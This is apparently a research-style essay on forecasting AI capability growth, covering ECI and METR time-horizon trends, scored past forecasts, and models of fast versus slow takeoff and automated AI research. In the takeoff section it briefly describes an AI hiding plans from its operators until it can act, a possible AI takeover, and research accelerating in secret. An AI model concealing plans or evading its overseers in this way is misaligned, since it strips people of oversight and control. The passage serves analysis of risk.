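Forecasting from any of these curves requires assuming that the relationship it measures will stay the same. That relationship changed between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The two models share a pre-trained network, so even a perfect forecast of pre-training loss would have missed R1's whole gain of 6.6 ECI points.

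A better pre-training method can change a or k in the formula, so the developer needs new small runs with that method. The benefit of some improvements also grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so a method that looks unimportant in small runs may matter a great deal at full size.

A new method becomes easier to forecast once someone has published results with it. DeepSeek's gain from reasoning training suggested that other companies could expect something similar. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gained 5.5 points, from 140.6 in July 2025 to 146.1 for its reasoning version that November, though some of that may come from other improvements in those four months. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, however, had gained only about one point. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 repeated OpenAI's earlier one, then Anthropic's was also partly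 foreseeable.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt's judgement in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jump agrees with the ECI.

The accompanying forecast was too cautious. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. The doubling time in 2025 had been about 135 days, but Greenblatt thought the release of o3 might have been a one-off bump, after which progress would slow toward the historical rate. METR later estimated the doubling time at 131 days.

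The ECI provides a check that isn't affected by METR's shortage of long tasks. At five ECI points per doubling, a doubling time of 170 days corresponds to 10.7 points a year, but the record ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

At Greenblatt's rate, the time horizon would reach two weeks, or about 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. At 131 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would grow to 80 hours by about June 2027. Greenblatt also gave a 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029. That forecast, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, cannot be scored yet.

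### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median because progress might have sped up.

By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. It had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. All 19 were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

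The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, but the conclusion is fairly robust. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, slightly less than removing the public tasks does for Opus 4.6.

| Starting point | Horizon at the end of 2026, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, about 5 hours in November 2025 | 42 hours |
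| Opus 4.6, about 12 hours in February 2026 | 68 hours |
| Opus 4.6 without public tasks, about 7 hours | 41 hours |

All three projections are above Cotra's 80th percentile. The new guess requires even faster growth, because going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December means doubling about every 108 days. This seems plausible given the ECI. At five points per doubling, the rise from Opus 4.5's 150 to the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November would correspond to an increase from 5 hours to about 140. However, this applies the conversion well beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

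Nobody can score the January forecast exactly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite Cotra used. Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. A project that takes a person a year can often be split into many shorter tasks, so an agent that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to do much of it.

Greenblatt and Cotra both gave too much weight to the slower long-run trend after the pace had changed. Neither error came from missing a sudden jump. A forecaster who assumed the most recent rate would continue would have done better in both cases, but the same assumption would have failed just before the 2024 break.

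### Testing Epoch's September forecast

Epoch AI's September 2026 trend line offers a more recent test. It predicts a score of 168.8 for a model that sets a new record on 3 December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding the usual scatter of models around it. It used scores as of 1 September, so any model released since then is a fair test of the prediction.

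Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a record score of 174. On that day the trend line was at 167.9 and the interval ended at about 173.9, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and almost exactly at the upper limit. The score is inside the December interval, but the relevant date is the release date.

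The score and the interval also come from different versions of the index. By November, Epoch had switched to a Bayesian method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Bogaart and colleagues say the switch moved scores by only about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But the score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose three points, from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published before Fable 5.2 came out, to 169 in November. The new method may not be the only reason, because new benchmark results can also shift scores.

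The table shows how Fable 5.2 would compare with the September trend if its score on the old version had been different:

| Difference between versions | Score on the old version | Months ahead of trend | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 5.2 | At the upper limit |
| One point, the average change | 173 | 4.3 | Inside |
| Three points, as for GPT-6 Astra | 171 | 2.6 | Inside |

If the new method lowered Fable 5.2's score instead, the model would be clearly outside the interval. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the estimates also depend on how perfect scores are handled. In the ECI's formula, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters because 99% is 4.6 in log-odds and 99.9% is 6.9. The strongest models have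 the most perfect scores, so their estimates are likely to be affected most.

The other new models provide weaker tests. Either of GPT-6 Astra's scores would have been inside the interval at any date between the start of September and Fable 5.2's release. Hong names GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the ECI, so GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least about 169. That is slightly above the mid-November line, and the model would be inside the interval unless it also reached about 174. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on a different index.

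No Gemini 4 model was in the ECI's top two, so Google had not set a record to check against the interval. Artificial Analysis also found only a small gain from Gemini 4 Carbon to Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November.

The September forecast has therefore narrowly held up. A model that follows the trend has a 5% chance of scoring above the interval. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two new record-holders and 14% with three. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2 "just one data point". Epoch could run a cleaner test by rescoring the 13 older record-holders with the new method, refitting the trend line and comparing Fable 5.2 with it.

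### Signs that appear before a release

A forecaster can improve on the trend by watching for changes in its causes:

| Sign | What it can help predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres and chip shipments | How much compute a company could use | Whether it will use the compute for one large model |
| A larger class of model | A gain on top of the company's own trend | How well the company can train a model of that size |
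| A new training method in a smaller or rival model | That the old trend may soon be too low | The size of the gain in a frontier model |
| An early demonstration | The direction of the change | The final model's cost, date and performance |
| The developer's own small training runs | Loss and some benchmark scores | Skills that appear only in large models |

Data centre growth gives the longest warning but predicts only part of the gain. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If frontier training compute grew equally fast, it would add about 4 to 6 ECI points a year on the two slopes used earlier, compared with the 14 that the frontier has gained. They also report that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips in one quarter. This shows that someone will soon have much more computing power, but they may use it to run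 existing models for customers rather than to train new ones.

Larger models have only sometimes scored well above trend. Mythos Preview was probably much larger than Opus 4.6, and it scored well above Anthropic's trend. GPT-4.5 was also very large, but it scored only about two points above the trend for non-reasoning models. It also scored five points lower than o1, which had been released two months earlier.

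Demonstrations can exaggerate a coming jump. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's results in December 2024 were well beyond what people had expected, but that its release was slower and underwhelming by comparison. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it was only about five weeks ahead of Epoch's reasoning trend.

The best evidence for a forecast comes from small training runs, and only the developer has it. Companies could record their predictions before training ends and publish them with the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If a company had predicted the score, outsiders would know that a jump on the public chart came from methods the company already understood.

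## What do the causes of past jumps imply for fast or slow takeoff?

Most causes of past jumps are self-limiting. Extra computing power costs money, rivals copy new methods, and a cheap stage of training becomes expensive as it grows. AI research done by AI is the main exception, because each improved model could help build the next. Whether this would produce a fast takeoff depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much computing power testing them takes.

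### Three views of takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects an abrupt takeoff. His *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013) argues that the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional intelligence an AI gains by working on AI design. If each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, capability could rise suddenly.

Yudkowsky also argues that small differences in design can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans, but they don't get a tenth of the way to building a nuclear plant. Similarly, an AI that could hide most of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near normal until very powerful AI arrives, so there would be little economic warning.

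Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, holds the best-known opposing view. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one, because someone will probably build a slightly worse system first, and it would have almost as much effect. He replies to the chimpanzee comparison that AI developers are selecting for usefulness, which evolution was not, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily.

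Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At roughly today's growth rate of 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even the "slow" scenario involves growth about six times as fast as today's, followed by even faster growth.

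Christiano has never ruled out a fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave it about a one-in-three chance. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was predicting very rapid progress very soon and saw a possibility of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months.

Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of tools and scaffolds, built a model in which AI capability depends on effective compute. Effective compute grows with spending, better chips and better algorithms, and it grows faster as AI takes over more of the research. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports the model's main result, that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is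 very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

According to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Davidson and Cotra came close on the model's inputs for spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed 30% a year, but it was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times as efficient at the actual rate.

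The ECI has risen steadily since late 2024, which fits Christiano's and Davidson's views better than Yudkowsky's. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the index measures test scores and his argument is about how much a system can do in the world once it crosses a threshold.

### What each cause would produce

If compute growth were the main cause of capability gains, takeoff would probably be slow, because money, chip production and electricity all limit how fast companies can add compute. Compute growth at its recent pace would account for less than half of the frontier's yearly gain in ECI points.

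A company could still cause a jump by putting more of its existing chips into one training run. If OpenAI had used all of its research and development compute for its final training run in 2024, instead of about a tenth, training compute would have risen tenfold. A tenfold increase corresponds to 9 to 15 ECI points on the two slopes used earlier, or 8 to 13 months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI could have done this only once, and it would have had no compute left for experiments.

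A new method produces a one-time jump in capability, and rivals then copy it. For example, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. If progress came mainly from such discoveries, takeoff would be a series of jumps, and each leader would keep its advantage for months.

Some of the steps could be large, though. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Forethought adds that if an improvement is worth more in larger models, discovering it later makes the jump bigger. For example, if developers had still been using LSTMs at 10²² operations, switching to transformers would have been like increasing their compute about 340-fold. On the same slopes, that is 23 to 38 ECI points, or roughly one and a half to three years of recent progress at once. But such a delay seems unlikely, because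 even a badly built transformer would have been obviously better than an LSTM at that scale.

When developers scale up a stage of training that uses little compute, as they did with reinforcement learning, progress speeds up, then slows once that stage uses a lot of compute. To sustain a fast takeoff this way, developers would have to keep finding new stages that still use little compute.

Better tools and scaffolds can let a model use abilities it already has. They could produce the most sudden gains, since a company can install them overnight, and the gains could reach every existing model at about the same time. The model's underlying ability limits these gains, so better tools and scaffolds alone would produce a sudden rise and then a plateau.

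AI research done by AI differs from the other causes because it could strengthen all of them. Automated researchers could look for new methods, build practice environments, and improve scaffolds and chip designs. The improved models could then do the same work better.

### When progress speeds itself up

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual way to model this, which comes from the economics of innovation:

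growth rate of software = δ × labour^λ × software level^(−β)

The software level measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, labour is the amount of research work, and δ is a constant. λ determines how much faster progress becomes with more researchers. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

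With human researchers, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them. With a fixed number of chips, labour therefore rises in proportion to the software level, and the formula becomes

growth rate of software ∝ software level^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. The table shows how long ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took six months.

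| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Takes 7% longer | 7.0 years |
| 0 | Takes the same time | 5.0 years |
| 0.1 | Takes 7% less time | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | Takes 29% less time | 1.7 years |
| 1 | Takes half the time | 1.0 year |

Passing the threshold doesn't by itself produce an abrupt takeoff. With a difference of 0.1, it takes ten doublings for the doubling time to halve. The equation's solution reaches infinity in finite time, but in reality something would stop the process first.

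The model also leaves out gains in AI's intelligence. It describes AI becoming more efficient, which increases the amount of AI labour. Automated researchers could also work on making AI smarter, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something like a lower bound on what could happen.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ ÷ β, called the returns to software research, which has a threshold of 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows published estimates both above and below 1. Many of them assume that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, but the best guess in the article is now tenfold. For the same growth in research effort, using the tenfold figure would roughly double the estimated returns (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 is about 2.1).

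The estimates are too weak to decide the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence of returns above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but argues that the data are poor and the models misspecified. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the size of the acceleration, but describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers.

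### A fixed supply of computing for experiments

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Suppose research input follows the Cobb-Douglas formula in Cotra's calculation, with equal weight on labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute is fixed, doubling the software level doubles labour but multiplies research input by only √2. The growth rate then depends on software level^(λ/2 − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is more than twice β.

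With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software would take 19% less time than the last if labour were all that mattered, but 7% more if experiments also mattered and the compute for them were fixed. The same research ability could therefore produce an explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much experiments matter.

Better software might ease this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can use a small model to answer a question that used to require a large one, they can run more tests on the same chips. This helps less if they have to test ideas at close to full scale, and the largest models keep getting larger.

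The limit could also be stricter than under this formula. If research input is instead the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute, even unlimited labour could only double it. And if algorithms supply half of overall progress, the total pace would rise by at most 50%.

Recent progress at Anthropic is some evidence against a limit so strict that additional labour barely helps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. METR guesses that AI was mostly responsible. Davidson considers it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to test that.

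### Gains that need larger training runs

Compute may also limit progress because some methods help only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain grew with scale. They argue that shortages of chips or energy, or legal limits on compute, could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers would lose some of the benefit of new methods and might not recognise good ones in small experiments.

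Forethought used an early version of those results to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in training compute, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the progress at that fixed scale came from the switch to transformers, so without it the doubling time would have been much longer.

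This weakens the case for a takeoff driven by software alone. In the usual estimates of returns, research effort gets credit for gains that came partly from larger training runs. Epoch AI's article concludes that such estimates are too high. Its author leans against an explosion but gives a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

Forethought replies that scale dependence could also make an intelligence explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, past experience with small models is weak evidence about what remains to be found. An explosion that began with runs of 10³² operations might be able to use many methods that don't work at 10²⁷. Better training data may also depend less on scale than better architectures do. Epoch AI considers better data the more likely explanation for recent gains that came without much growth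 in training compute. Automated researchers could build many practice environments for reinforcement learning.

The argument from scale is therefore a good reason not to assume that software would keep improving at its past rate if compute were held fixed. It is weaker evidence that progress at today's scale would be slow, because nobody has run the corresponding experiments on models near that size.

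### The time each round takes

An improvement can't help with research until someone has built and installed it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one round of the feedback loop its generation time. Equations like the one above leave out this delay. If every round takes at least some minimum time, progress can still outpace any exponential curve, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain in each round.

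For example, in the table's last row, the sixth doubling would take less than six days. That isn't enough time to train a large network from scratch. If each round required a three-month training run, there could be only four rounds in a year.

An agent might improve its scaffold in days, while pre-training a network takes months and building better chips can take years. A sudden acceleration would therefore probably begin with scaffolds and post-training. It could continue at the same pace only if those quick improvements lasted until the slower ones arrived.

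Outsiders see only the models an AI company releases, so they might see a much more abrupt change than its staff do. If a company improved its models at twice the recent industry rate and released one every six months, each release would bring as much progress as the industry recently made in a year. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) warns of a more extreme case, in which research accelerates enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company.

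### What METR's findings change

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers how METR's assessment of Anthropic affects each one:

| Stage | Davidson's view after the assessment |
|---|---|
| A higher ECI score gives more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour gives more total research effort | Slightly stronger, though compute may still become a bottleneck |
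| More research effort gives a higher ECI score | A bit stronger |

The change in the first stage is the largest because Anthropic seems to have gained a great deal of research labour from about two years' worth of progress on the index. This brings full automation of AI research closer. It also makes an intelligence explosion more likely afterwards, since each further gain on the index should add more labour than Davidson previously thought.

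If Anthropic's progress doubled with little help from AI, either other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, grew faster, or ordinary research effort produced more progress than expected. In the second case, the third stage is stronger, which still makes an explosion more likely. Davidson concludes that progress could still go either way.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reacted more strongly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

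They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

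The group used several methods to forecast its arrival:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
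| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods use related data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods also leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Cotra allows for this acceleration and warns that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

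The 1.7-fold estimate depends on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused half of it, the figure would be 1.45, and if AI caused a quarter, it would be about 1.2.

The February 2027 date is the most sensitive to this guess. To produce it, the group ran its model with many settings and kept the runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so the date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If those runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because they then start from slower growth.

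Two of the methods don't use METR's guess of 80%. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending the staff estimates gives mid-2028. If METR's guess is wrong, short timelines would still be plausible, but the case for early 2027 would lose most of its support.

The low prior probability can also be a reason to doubt the new estimate. Someone who accepted the 4% figure would need evidence 24 times as likely with a 1.7-fold speed-up as without one to give the speed-up a 50% chance. METR may have seen evidence that strong, but the public hasn't. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that their model was wrong and have begun looking for the error.

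Their forecasts had already moved by April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found little reason to change the forecasts further. The large November revision came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly because they considered it urgent. They say it may contain modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

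Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. As the table of doublings shows, small changes in the rate of acceleration can change such dates considerably.

### The case for a slower takeoff

Sceptics can accept that AI is speeding up research and still doubt that the acceleration will continue. Toner and colleagues describe several ways it could stall, drawing on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

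AI may automate more and more of the work while the research produces too little improvement to sustain the feedback, which corresponds to λ below β. Progress could then speed up considerably as AI takes over from people and later slow down, even if AI does every task.

Some tasks may also remain beyond AI, which would limit how much it can speed up research. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual speed, research would go five times as fast. Doing 95% instantly would make it 20 times as fast, so the limit still allows very rapid progress. But the speed-up can't grow indefinitely unless AI also takes over the remaining tasks.

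As AI takes over coding and running experiments, researchers may also discover that further progress requires human work that nobody had thought to list as a task. Researchers would then remain central even if progress became very fast. The share of today's tasks that AI can do would not include this work.

The remaining tasks may also be systematically harder, because companies have automated the tasks easiest to specify. If AI is as weak at choosing research directions as it was at designing evaluations in METR's tests, extrapolating from coding will predict automation too early. But models were also getting better at designing evaluations, so this obstacle may not last.

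Automating AI research might also change AI companies more than the rest of the economy. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research, but they may need to collect new data before their systems can do other jobs well. In many sciences, even the best experts have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Better simulations and automated laboratories could shorten that process. Without them, AI could become superhuman at AI research well before it transformed the economy, leaving governments some time to respond.

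At the workshop, sceptics and people who expected fast progress could each explain away evidence that seemed to contradict them. For example, when AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics attributed this to a lack of general intelligence, while the others blamed poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI automated another set of tasks, those who expected fast progress thought the gain would speed up the next round of automation, while sceptics thought research would reach its next bottleneck sooner.
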